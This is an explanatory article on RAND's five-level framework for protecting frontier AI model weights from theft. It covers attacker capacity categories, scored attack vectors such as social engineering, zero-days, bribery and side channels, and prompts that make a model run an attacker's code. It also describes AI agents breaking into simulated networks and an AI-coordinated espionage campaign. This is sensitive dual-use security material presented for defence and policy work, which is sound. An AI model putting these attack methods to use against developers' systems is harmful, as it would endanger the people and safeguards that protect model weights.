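# The RAND five-level framework for securing AI model weights

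## Model weights and the origin of the RAND report

The RAND framework is a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, for protecting the weights of advanced AI models against theft. It comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation. RAND tied each level to a class of attack that a system at that level should withstand, from amateur attempts at SL1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at SL5. It also set a benchmark for each level, listing the measures it estimated to be the minimum. AI developers and policymakers have since used the levels to state how much protection a model has or needs.

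### What weights are and what a thief gains

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions that turns a text into a prediction of what comes next. Training runs very large amounts of text through the network and gradually adjusts the numbers in those calculations until the predictions are good. The weights are the resulting numbers. Engineers can describe the network's architecture, meaning the layout of the calculations, fairly briefly, but what the model has learned is in the weights. For a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day), they take up terabytes of storage. Jason Clinton, chief information security officer at Claude's developer, Anthropic, estimated in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*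 that he spent "almost half" of his working time protecting the one file that holds the weights.

RAND first argues that model weights need protection because developers invest so much in producing them. Training a frontier model takes computing power, data and training techniques, and the weights are the result. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, along with a rumour that GPT-4's training data exceeded ten terabytes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, at hundreds of millions of dollars.

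A thief avoids the cost of training and pays only for inference, or running the finished model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. (Tokens are word fragments, about four to every three words. RAND converts this price to $0.0065 "per word" but should have said per thousand words.) At half a cent per thousand tokens, the $78 million reported for training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The thief also needs some skill in machine learning and has to know the model's architecture, though the structure of the weights may reveal much of it. Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, called these requirements "fairly small potatoes" in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*.

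Theft also removes the developer's safeguards. A company that serves its model over the internet can monitor what customers ask for and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. It can't monitor a copy on someone else's machines, and whoever holds that copy can remove the refusals by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small scale. Nevo worried mainly about misuse of this kind, above all in biology. That shaped his answer when Rodriguez asked whether stolen weights would lose their value once a better model appeared. He replied that they would lose some value for a state in economic competition, though a theft might still save it years. He said they would remain just as useful to someone who wants to do harm with a model already capable of it.

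According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of such a theft as of December 2025, although some weights had leaked. In 2023 someone published the weights of Llama, which Meta was giving to almost anyone who asked, and in early 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers uploaded the French company's Miqu model to a public site. Nevo considered neither leak a real test of security, because neither company was guarding the weights closely. The evidence that a determined attacker could succeed therefore comes from attacks on other targets. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, a group that investigators linked to Russian intelligence inserted a backdoor into updates of a widely used network management product. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates, and the attackers picked out more than 200 of them, including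 Microsoft and the Pentagon, for closer attention. The attack went unnoticed for about 14 months.

### Why RAND started with the weights

RAND singled out the weights because they are valuable and because it judged them easier to defend than other valuable assets, such as the code and research ideas behind a model. An architecture is a small amount of information that someone could send over a network or memorize, and many researchers and engineers need to know it to do their jobs. Training data often comes from public websites or commercial aggregators, so the developer never had exclusive control of it.

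The weights differ on both counts. Nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers, and defenders can watch for a transfer of that size. A company uses its weights constantly, but most uses do not require anyone to read the full file. Customers need the model's answers, and researchers often need only certain operations on the model. The company can therefore put the weights behind an interface that performs those operations and resists copying.

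RAND's later work on research secrets supports the contrast. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that the techniques which improve AI systems are generally spread over source code, documents, messages and people's heads rather than held in one digital artefact. A brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass some of them on. A company could therefore keep its weights safe and still leak the knowledge of how to make them. But RAND had argued in 2024 that an attacker with that knowledge still has to find the computing power and data and train a model, whereas an attacker with the weights can start using the model at once.

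### The vocabulary of attack and defence

A *zero-day* is a software flaw that the vendor and the wider security community have not yet discovered or have not yet mitigated. The name refers to the number of days the vendor has had to deal with it. Keeping software up to date does not protect against a zero-day, because no update exists for it. When RAND wrote its report, individual zero-days sold for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, depending on the platform. An earlier RAND study, from 2017, found that the median time between an exploit developer discovering a flaw and an outside party discovering it was five years.

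An *insider threat* is harm from someone who has legitimate access, such as an employee. Staff may act maliciously or make mistakes, and outsiders can bribe, threaten or deceive them. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris a calculation to show how quickly the risk adds up. Suppose that 50 employees can read the weights and their employer is 98 per cent sure that each one won't leak them. If the risks are independent, the chance that nobody leaks the weights is 0.98 to the fiftieth power, or about 36 per cent, which leaves a nearly two in three chance of a leak.

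An *air gap* is the absence of any network connection between a sensitive system and the outside world. Attackers can still cross air gaps, usually with a USB drive that someone carries from one machine to another. RAND cited the security company ESET, which counted 17 malware frameworks that had crossed air gaps over 15 years, all with suspected links to states. Air gaps also fail by accident. One expert told RAND that unintended communication occurred about 300 times a year on classified networks, many of which automatically check for contact with the internet.

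A *side channel* is a physical by-product of computation, such as heat, sound, timing or electricity use, from which an observer can work out what the machine is processing. For example, the encryption method RSA multiplies and squares numbers, and the two operations draw different amounts of power. An attacker who records the power use can recover the numbers and break the encryption. Many experts doubt that anyone could extract a full set of weights this way, because side channels carry little data. But an attacker may need only the key that decrypts the weights, which is much smaller.

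A *penetration test* is an attack that the owner of a system commissions to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. *Red-teaming* is similar, but the testers imitate a particular kind of adversary, sometimes with physical break-ins as well as hacking.

### From the interim report to the final one

Security specialists knew all these methods long before 2024, but AI companies had begun to make public promises that depended on defeating them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework in December. Such policies set safety requirements that the company commits to meet, based on a model's capabilities and risks. RAND observed that companies often defined the levels in these policies by the attackers a model should be secure against, but had "not yet defined concrete plans for security measures". An outsider could not tell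 from such a policy what the company would have to build, buy or forbid to keep those attackers out. Governments had the same difficulty. A White House executive order of 2023 required developers of certain powerful models to document the physical and digital measures that protected their weights, and officials would need some way to judge those measures.

In 2023, RAND published an interim report by Nevo, Dan Lahav, Ajay Karpur, Jeff Alstott and Jason Matheny. According to VentureBeat, it already contained the argument that weights are the product of many costly prerequisites, and a list of 40 "meaningfully distinct" attack vectors, or ways to advance towards stealing the weights. Nevo told VentureBeat that the models of the time were not the concern, but that their successors might well matter for national security within two years.

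The final report followed on 30 May 2024, and RAND announced it that day in *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024), an issue of its policy newsletter. A revision in June added acknowledgements, corrected formatting and added to the appendix on attack vectors. Four of the interim authors, Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and Alstott, wrote the final version with Yogev Bar-On and Henry Alexander Bradley. All were at RAND except Lahav, who was at Pattern Labs, a security company that now operates as Irregular and presents the work on its page *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND attributes the funding to "gifts from RAND supporters", whom it does not name.

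### How the authors worked

The main source was a set of interviews with 32 experts:

| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| Government national security personnel specialising in information security | 6 |
| Prominent experts from the information security industry | 6 |
| Senior information security staff at frontier AI companies | 8 |
| Other senior staff at frontier AI companies | 6 |
| Independent AI experts who had worked at frontier AI organisations | 4 |
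| Insider threat experts | 2 |

Eighteen of the 32 experts RAND interviewed worked, or had worked, at the kind of organisation the recommendations address. (The report's conclusion gives the total as 31, without explaining the difference.) They gave RAND knowledge it would have struggled to find elsewhere, though they also had a stake in what would count as reasonable security. The interviewers asked which attacks AI companies underrated and which measures were worth the money and lost productivity. They also asked whom else to consult, so the group grew partly by recommendation, and the results are not a survey of the profession. RAND warned that not every expert supported every conclusion.

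In addition to the interviews, the authors reviewed several hundred written sources, including academic papers, government documents and press reports. They used much of this material to document real attacks. They borrowed ideas from established security frameworks, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's Cybersecurity Framework, but created their own categories, partly so that readers outside the security industry could understand them.

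*Securing AI Model Weights* first sorts attacks into five categories according to the resources behind them. It then lists 38 attack vectors, including each one if there was evidence of its use in the real world or if most of the experts who commented on it thought it nascent but likely. The list also includes a few advanced methods because several experts said such attacks had taken place, even though no public evidence existed. This makes the list harder to check, but limiting it to published cases would have left out much of what states do in secret. Experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for each category of attacker, first individually and later in workshops where they could debate their estimates. Finally, the report defines five security levels and assigns protective measures to them. The feasibility estimates guided this assignment but did not determine it, and the benchmarks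 were revised over several rounds of comment.

### What the report leaves out

RAND covered only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. Mimicry includes distillation, in which an attacker puts many questions to a model and trains a new one on the answers. RAND did not cover tampering, although SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, a trade-press article on the report, opens with the danger of "poisoned" weights that make a model's output wrong or dangerous. RAND also excluded outages, misuse of a model through its normal customer interface, and how to respond to a theft. AI developers can take the report's measures themselves. RAND acknowledged that governments and outside researchers could help, but left their part to other work.

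The framework applies only to models whose weights somebody has reason to keep secret. Once a developer has released a model's weights to the public, there is no point in guarding copies. Whether developers should release them is a separate question, and people were actively debating it when the interim report appeared. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton, whom VentureBeat quoted, saw real benefits in open models and only limited evidence that they add to the risk from closed models and existing technology. William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, thought it "too late" to worry about leaks, since capable weights were already freely available. Clinton agreed that the open models of the day did not pose the greatest risks, so he wanted governments to regulate frontier models first. RAND held that the decision to release a model should depend on whether its risks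 justify controlling access. Its report covered the cases in which they do and did not try to settle the wider debate.

RAND's recommendations rest on two technical assumptions. The first is that frontier models are large and likely to grow, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. If capable models became much smaller, this advantage would shrink. The second is that a commercial model must be available online, usually through an interface that customers' software can call at any time. This rules out the simplest protection, disconnecting the weights from every network. RAND expected most of its findings to apply to other frontier models with the same two properties.

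## Operational capacity as the measure of the attacker

RAND measures an attack by its operational capacity (OC), the resources and capabilities behind a single operation. It defines five categories, OC1 to OC5, and matches each to the security level (SL) with the same number, so a system at SL3 should withstand OC3 operations. RAND defines each category by comparison with a hypothetical group of people who have a certain amount of skill, time and money.

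| Category and title | People and skill | Time | Budget | Infrastructure | Prior access to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | $1,000 | None | None |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal | None |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major | None |
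| OC3, insider threats | Much less expertise than the ten professionals | Not stated | Much less than the ten professionals | Much less than the ten professionals | Significant, such as a senior researcher's |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | $10 million | Vast, with state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications | Not stated |
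| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known | Years | $1 billion | State-level, built over decades, with the same state resources | Developed over decades |

Infrastructure here means what the attackers have before the operation begins, such as servers and hacking tools. The figures are upper limits, because each category covers operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" the group RAND describes.

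Attackers' resources increase unevenly from one category to the next. The next table converts the definitions into working days, assuming that "several" means four, "years" means four years, and a working year has 250 days.

| Category | Effort in working days | Increase in effort | Increase in budget | Budget per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 4 | | | $62,500 |
| OC2 | 20 | 5 times | 10 times | $125,000 |
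| OC3 (the ten professionals) | about 830 | 42 times | 100 times | $300,000 |
| OC4 | 25,000 | 30 times | 10 times | $100,000 |
| OC5 | 1,000,000 | 40 times | 100 times | $250,000 |

The step from OC1 to OC2 is by far the smallest. Effort increases fivefold, from several working days to several working weeks, whatever number "several" stands for. A developer moving from SL2 to SL3 has to prepare for attackers with 100 times the money and about 40 times the labour.

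The budget for OC4 comes to $100,000 per person per year, which is a third of the figure for OC3 and would hardly cover the salaries of 100 specialists. This is probably because an intelligence agency already employs its specialists and owns its tools, so the budget for one operation leaves out most of what the agency contributes. OC4 also includes things that a criminal group would struggle to buy at any price, such as legal cover. The step from OC3 to OC4 is therefore larger than the tenfold increase in budget suggests.

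### Operations rather than actors

Because the categories classify operations, the same attacker can appear in several of them. RAND places experienced hackers in OC1 when they attack targets indiscriminately, and capable hacker groups in OC2 when the target is a low priority for them. It estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but reserves OC5 for the most capable states' few top-priority operations.

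The figures RAND collected on state hacking make these frequencies plausible. A hundred simultaneous OC4 operations would occupy 10,000 people, and the director of the FBI implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers. US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, though some may have been smaller than OC4. In 2020 the Pentagon allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations, enough to fund three OC5 operations at full budget. North Korea reportedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year, so it could in principle save up for one, but it may not have the required expertise, which is years ahead of the public state of the art.

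A developer worried about a particular state has to estimate how much of its capacity that state would devote to stealing the model's weights. That amount can change as the model becomes more valuable, even if the state's abilities stay the same. Summaries of the framework can easily miss this point. For example, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the five tiers as a way to distinguish between "adversary groups".

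The category titles can also mislead. RAND calls them intuitive examples and gives priority to the written definitions. OC3 includes well-resourced terrorist organisations and industrial spies, although its title mentions neither. A crime syndicate that put 50 people and $5 million into a year-long operation would exceed OC3, even though the title mentions crime syndicates.

RAND also made the categories cumulative, so each includes the capacities of all those below it. An intelligence agency can guess passwords and send deceptive emails just as an amateur can, and often needs nothing more sophisticated. The security levels are therefore cumulative too, and a system that can withstand OC4 must also withstand OC1 to OC3.

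Real operations will rarely match a category in every respect. Suppose a company hires 30 hackers for $5 million to steal a competitor's weights. The operation has more people and money than OC3 allows, but none of the state resources of OC4. RAND describes the categories as "thresholds along a continuum of capabilities" and advises readers to choose the one that best fits the threat they foresee, then adjust their defences where the threat differs from it.

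A more detailed scheme could describe such a company better. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* discusses one with twelve types of attacker, such as criminal, hacker and terrorist, and a separate seven-level scale of sophistication from "none" to "strategic". That makes 84 combinations, with no obvious way to rank an advanced terrorist against an expert criminal. RAND acknowledged that attackers differ in funding, expertise, numbers, access and infrastructure, but combined all of these in one scale. Developers and policymakers wanted to require more security as models become more capable, so they needed categories in a definite order.

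### Insiders and crime syndicates in one category

The insiders in OC3 are hard to place in this order by resources alone. A disgruntled researcher who copies files from a work computer may have less money and less hacking skill than the lone professional in OC2, but has access that the outside attackers in OC1, OC2 and OC3 all lack.

RAND groups insiders and syndicates together because robust defence against either takes a comparable level of investment. The measures overlap "partially but not fully", so the SL3 benchmark includes those needed against both.

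The claim that defences against insiders and outsiders overlap is convincing, because an outsider who has stolen an employee's password or taken over their laptop looks much like that employee to the rest of the network. The developer can limit both attackers by letting fewer people reach the weights and making those people use an interface that resists copying. Other measures mainly address one of the two. Watching staff for warning signs does little to stop a gang abroad, and updating software quickly does little to stop a researcher who already has authorised access.

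The claim about cost is harder to assess because RAND gives no figures for it. The comparison probably also varies between companies. Much of the cost of limiting access is lost research time, so it may be low where five engineers need to work with the weights and high where several hundred do. If the costs do differ, a developer at SL3 is still protected against both kinds of attacker and at worst has paid for some protection it did not need.

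The grouping creates a bigger problem at SL2, which does not cover insiders at all, even though RAND calls them "one of the biggest risks for a system at this level". A company that follows the levels in order would finish its defences against lone outside professionals before starting on those against its own staff. Taking some of the insider measures early would make sense for a company where many employees can read the weights.

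The grouping also produces a composite attacker who may not exist, because RAND rated each category's ability to carry out each method of attack by the category's most capable member for that method. The resulting OC3 attacker has both the hacking skills of ten professionals and the access of a senior researcher. A typical syndicate or disgruntled employee doesn't have both, but a syndicate that bribes an employee does. The combination is therefore reasonable to defend against, even if it exaggerates the threat from most attackers in the category.

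### Recruited staff, domestic governments and existing tools

Suppose now that the employee works for a foreign state. An ordinary insider case belongs in OC3, but this operation belongs in OC4 or OC5 because the definition covers all the resources behind it. An intelligence service can give its recruit zero-days, custom hardware, training in avoiding detection and an escape plan. RAND includes human intelligence among the skills of OC4 and OC5, and lists bribery, extortion and the placing of job candidates as methods of attack.

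The developer may be unable to tell whether a researcher is acting out of anger or under a state's instruction, because the researcher has the same permissions in both cases. It may find out only when a measure that would stop an angry researcher acting alone fails. A state can also use very little of its capacity in an operation. If an intelligence officer pays one employee for a copy of the weights and offers no technical help, the operation is close to OC3, even though a very capable state is behind it.

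Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes that a foreign nation, rather than the developer's own government, is trying to take the weights in secret, and the definition of OC4 refers to "foreign intelligence agencies". The report warns that developers will have a significantly harder time than its discussion implies if they are based in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for cyber or physical operations at home.

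Staffing and budget are poor measures of the threat from a developer's own government. It may be able to order the company to hand over the weights, detain its staff or send armed officers into its data centre, without needing 100 specialists or a year of preparation. The OC4 definition mentions legal cover, but for a foreign service this mostly means protecting its own people from the consequences, whereas a domestic government can use the law to take the weights. Two developers with identical defences could therefore face very different risks from the same government if only one is within its jurisdiction. RAND warns of this but does not adjust its categories for it.

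Security specialists often judge an attack by its price, which can also understate the threat from states, because their operations have a low marginal cost. In RAND's example, a specialist might say that it costs $500,000 to buy or develop an exploit that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser. A state that has already developed such an exploit can use it against another target for far less. A developer that considered only attackers with $500,000 to spend on targeting it would overlook a state that could do so with a few days' extra work.

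The definitions account for an attacker's earlier investments fairly well, provided that nobody reads the budget alone. They list infrastructure separately, so an operation that costs $10,000 but draws on decades of investment is well above OC2. An attacker without such investments has to pay the market price for zero-days. At the prices RAND quoted in 2024, the entire OC2 budget would buy one of the cheapest, and even the OC3 budget would be too small for one of the most expensive.

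### AI agents and a scale of people and dollars

All these definitions assume that skilled work takes skilled people's time. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, have weakened that assumption since RAND wrote its report.

RAND itself has documented part of the change in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), a study commissioned by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. The study tested whether AI helps people with less than expert skill carry out cyberattacks. Participants attempted capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a vulnerable practice system. They had eight hours and chatbots based on the leading models of August 2025, according to *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). They almost never solved the harder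 challenges, and the benefit from AI was not statistically significant.

Sperisen and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour and all of them for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the human supervisors did little beyond dealing with stalled processes. An OC1 attacker has 50 times that amount to spend and several days to work. However, the practice systems had no active defenders, and the researchers concluded that future tests should include them.

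AISI's own test used a much better protected target. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network, in every run they completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. No model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April. AISI had planted a route into that network, but not into Zero Energy.

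*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the test network, which AISI built with the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. The network represented a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate account systems for its corporate, management and research sections. Each model began on a machine that could reach the network but had no account there. Its goal was to gain control of the Windows systems in the research section by recovering the administrator's password hash, a short string derived from the password. AISI gave it no help beyond stating this goal. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429.

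Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally restrict the models' use for hacking. The machines had automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to alarms. According to Zorz, a Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's configuration also let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. In other respects the network may have been harder to attack than a real one, since it had no employees to deceive and no neglected old systems.

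The narrow goal matters most for weight theft. A password hash of this type is 16 bytes long, while the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. The models were able to gain control of a research network, but they did not have to move a huge file out of it unnoticed.

Even so, the result is hard to place on RAND's scale by cost. The median run cost $168 and took less than a day, so the OC1 budget would pay for five of them, yet the models did work far beyond an amateur's ability. AISI, quoted by Zorz, says they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and "built or repaired their own tools". They drew on knowledge of cryptography and operating system internals.

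The wording of the definitions suggests a better reading, in which an operation belongs to a category if it is about as capable as the group of people described, whether or not people carry it out. Horsepower similarly rates engines by comparison with horses. An AI-run attack that achieves what ten experienced professionals could achieve in several months is then an OC3 operation, even if it costs $168. The numbers of people and dollars in the definitions then represent amounts of human work at 2024 prices.

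Measuring attackers by operational capacity keeps the categories usable, but a developer can infer much less from them about its likely attackers. In 2024 a developer could infer from the OC3 definition that few people could mount such an operation, because few had a million dollars and a team of experts. That inference now needs regular checking, because the median cost of breaking into Zero Energy was 61 per cent lower with GPT-6.2 Astra than with GPT-6 Astra. RAND's examples of who belongs in each category are the most outdated part, especially the hobbyists in OC1, since a hobbyist with an unrestricted agent may be capable of much more.

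The upper part of the scale has held up better. AI agents mainly replace skill, labour and time. They do not give an attacker legal cover, a tap on a telecommunications network or a recruit inside the company. These separate OC4 from OC3, so an amateur who uses AI may resemble a crime syndicate well before an intelligence agency. AI agents also have technical limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none in the top "Elite" group.

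AI doesn't necessarily help weak attackers more than strong ones. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), including researchers from RAND and Irregular, examined nine kinds of attack, such as ransomware by OC3 attackers and the disruption of infrastructure by OC4 attackers. They estimated how AI changed the number of attackers, how often they tried, how often they succeeded and how much damage they did. They estimated that the AI systems of the time increased the risk in seven of the nine cases, with no consistent tendency to favour low-level or high-level attackers. Many of the underlying estimates came from language models simulating experts, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Models have also improved a great deal since then. The finding is still worth taking seriously,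 because an agency with 100 specialists can also give each of them an AI agent.

Attacks outside the laboratory also show that counting an attacker's techniques would measure operational capacity no better than counting people and dollars. Anthropic applied MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, to attacks that involved AI. An espionage campaign that the company disrupted in 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100, although the attackers used about as many techniques as medium-risk actors. They stood out because an AI agent coordinated the work, which the catalogue had no entry for.

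Easier access to expertise also affects how many attacks a developer should expect. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues most defences rely on "attacker scarcity", the assumption that sophisticated attacks need rare experts and can therefore reach only a few targets at a time. A software company with 50 employees may be safe from such experts because they have more valuable targets. If AI does the difficult parts of the work, the experts can be less selective. Defenders can use AI as well, but Irregular thinks attackers gain more, because they can concentrate on the weakest point while defenders have to protect everything.

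RAND's categories rate individual operations and don't account for how many an attacker attempts. Suppose a system defeats 99 of every 100 operations in a given category. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 per cent for ten attempts and 95 per cent for 300. Real attempts are not fully independent, since defenders can learn from those they detect. RAND noted in 2024 that repeated attempts raise the overall chance of success, but developers have to estimate the number of attempts themselves.

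## How attack methods were scored and assigned to levels

To help developers work out what each category of attacker could do, RAND listed 38 attack vectors and estimated how likely an operation in each category, from OC1 to OC5, is to succeed with each vector. These estimates guided RAND's choice of protective measures for each security level.

### The nine categories of attack vector

| Category | Vectors | Example |
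|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a known flaw in software that the company has not updated |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Breaking the encryption that a login system relies on |
| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | Finding a forgotten, poorly protected copy of the weights |
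| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Writing a prompt that makes a model run the attacker's code |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Tapping a cable |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Leaving an infected USB stick in the company car park |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Hiding malicious code in a package that the company's software uses |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

The categories mainly serve to make the list readable, and they overlap. Hackers stole customer data from the American retailer Target by breaking into a heating and ventilation contractor and using its access to reach Target's network. RAND cites this case under two vectors in different categories.

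To be on the list, a vector needed evidence of real use or, failing that, enough support from the experts. It also had to bring an attacker directly closer to the weights, so RAND left out training data poisoning and prompts that manipulate a model without running code.

The total also depends on how finely one divides the methods. RAND counts the use of individual zero-days and access to zero-days "at scale" as two vectors, because defending against someone with 50 unknown flaws is very different from defending against someone with two. A monitoring program may catch the attacker with two, but the attacker with 50 can probably disable it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later made this reasoning explicit in their own list, counting a vector as separate only if it requires separate security measures.

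### What a feasibility score means

Each attack vector has five feasibility scores, one for each category of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20 per cent chance of success, and each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 per cent. These percentages depend on a common set of assumptions that RAND gave its experts.

The experts were to assume that the target is an average technology company with widely available protections, equivalent to the SL1 benchmark. For vectors that defeat a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, they were to assume that the target also has that defence. An attack succeeds if it brings the attacker meaningfully closer to the weights, even if several more attacks have to follow. Running code on a random company laptop with no useful permissions does not count.

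A note under the table refers to "a single arbitrary actor", but the definition the experts used specifies the most capable member of each category.

An attack succeeds only if a weakness exists, the attacker can exploit it, and the attacker is willing to accept the cost and risk. These conditions explain some surprising scores. Incorrect configuration scores 3 for OC3, OC4 and OC5, probably because even the best attacker cannot exploit a configuration error that doesn't exist. Military takeover scores only 2 for OC5 because of its enormous cost and the likely retaliation, although RAND thinks a state would not find it too difficult to seize a data centre. This score could rise if states came to value model weights more highly, even if their military strength stayed the same.

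The following rows show how differently the scores can develop from OC1 to OC5.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (deceiving staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Use of individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Zero-days at scale (a large, steady supply) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
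| Candidate placement (getting an agent hired) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Almost any attacker can use social engineering because it is cheap and other people sell the tools. RAND found a phishing service that could defeat multifactor authentication (a login that requires a second proof of identity) for $400 a month, well within the OC1 budget. Mostly states have access to zero-days at scale, which they can obtain by law. China, for example, requires people who discover zero-days to tell the government before telling the product's vendor.

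The score for bribery rises from 1 at OC2 to 4 at OC3. Extortion has the same five scores, and no other vector rises as much in one step. The extortion scores are hard to reconcile with RAND's own observation that even minor criminals can find out where someone lives and threaten to stab them. The experts may have doubted that a lone hacker would make such a threat.

RAND scores side-channel attacks at 1 for attackers up to OC3. Yet it cites researchers who extracted decryption keys from outside a room with $3,000 worth of equipment, which an OC2 attacker could afford. Getting that equipment close enough to the right machine in a guarded data centre is probably much harder than buying it.

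Candidate placement takes years of preparation, but a state does not have to start over for each target. Many employers look for similar qualities, so an intelligence service can use agents it trained long before it became interested in a particular company.

Nobody can calculate the overall chance of a theft from these scores. Each score already includes the attacker's ability to carry out any other attacks that have to come first, so multiplying the chances for each step of an operation would count those attacks twice. The scores also assume the target is an SL1 company, so they do not give the chance of success against a company with stronger defences.

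Even for a company at SL1, the scores are less reassuring than one might expect. SL1 should stop amateurs, yet the score of 3 for social engineering means that a capable amateur has a 40 to 60 per cent chance of taking a real step towards the weights. This does not contradict the level, because such a step is still far from theft. But RAND concedes that SL1 does not provide reliable security against "all but the most trivial attackers".

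### From scores to security levels

RAND treats an attack vector as feasible for a category of attackers if its score for that category is above 1. It assigns measures against the vector to the lowest security level whose matching attackers can feasibly use it. Each category includes the capacities of those below it, so a vector's score never falls from one category to the next higher one, and every vector has exactly one starting level.

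In the rows above, social engineering first scores above 1 at OC1, so measures against it start at SL1. Individual zero-days belong to SL2, and zero-days at scale and bribery to SL3. Side channels and candidate placement belong to SL4, and military takeover to SL5. Applying the rule to all 38 vectors gives this distribution:

| Category | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
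| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Undermining the access control system | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Bypassing the primary security system | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AI-specific attacks | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Unauthorised physical access | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Supply chain attacks | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Human intelligence | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
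| **Total** | **10** | **5** | **14** | **8** | **1** |

SL3 adds more attack vectors than any other level. A developer has to deal with 15 of the 38 vectors at SL2 and 29 at SL3, including most of those that involve spying on people or getting into buildings. Attackers at SL3 also have much more money and labour than those at SL2.

SL5 adds only one vector, military takeover, which makes the step from SL4 look much smaller than it is. Between OC4 and OC5, the score rises for 24 of the 38 vectors, and the number with the top score of 5 grows from 9 to 20. The most capable states mostly use the same methods as other intelligence agencies but succeed more often. The rule does not reflect this because it depends only on where a vector first becomes feasible. RAND therefore needed other reasons for most of what it put into SL5.

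RAND writes in the main text that eight vectors score 1 for OC1 to OC3 but more than 1 for "OC4 or OC5". The table shows that the correct number is nine, because eight vectors become feasible at OC4 and military takeover becomes feasible at OC5.

According to the report's summary, "about a dozen" vectors are likely infeasible for nonstate attackers but feasible for states. The stated rule gives nine, and no count based on the threshold of 1 gives about a dozen. A looser count comes close, with 11 vectors scoring no more than 2 for OC3 and at least 4 for OC5, but this may be a coincidence. The summary's figure may also come from an earlier version of the scores.

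### How much depends on the threshold

A vector with a score of 1 may still have nearly a 20 per cent chance of success, which is high for something the rule treats as infeasible, especially if attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Vectors with a 1 per cent or 19 per cent chance per attempt would also score 1, but their chances of success over 20 attempts would be about 18 per cent and almost 99 per cent.

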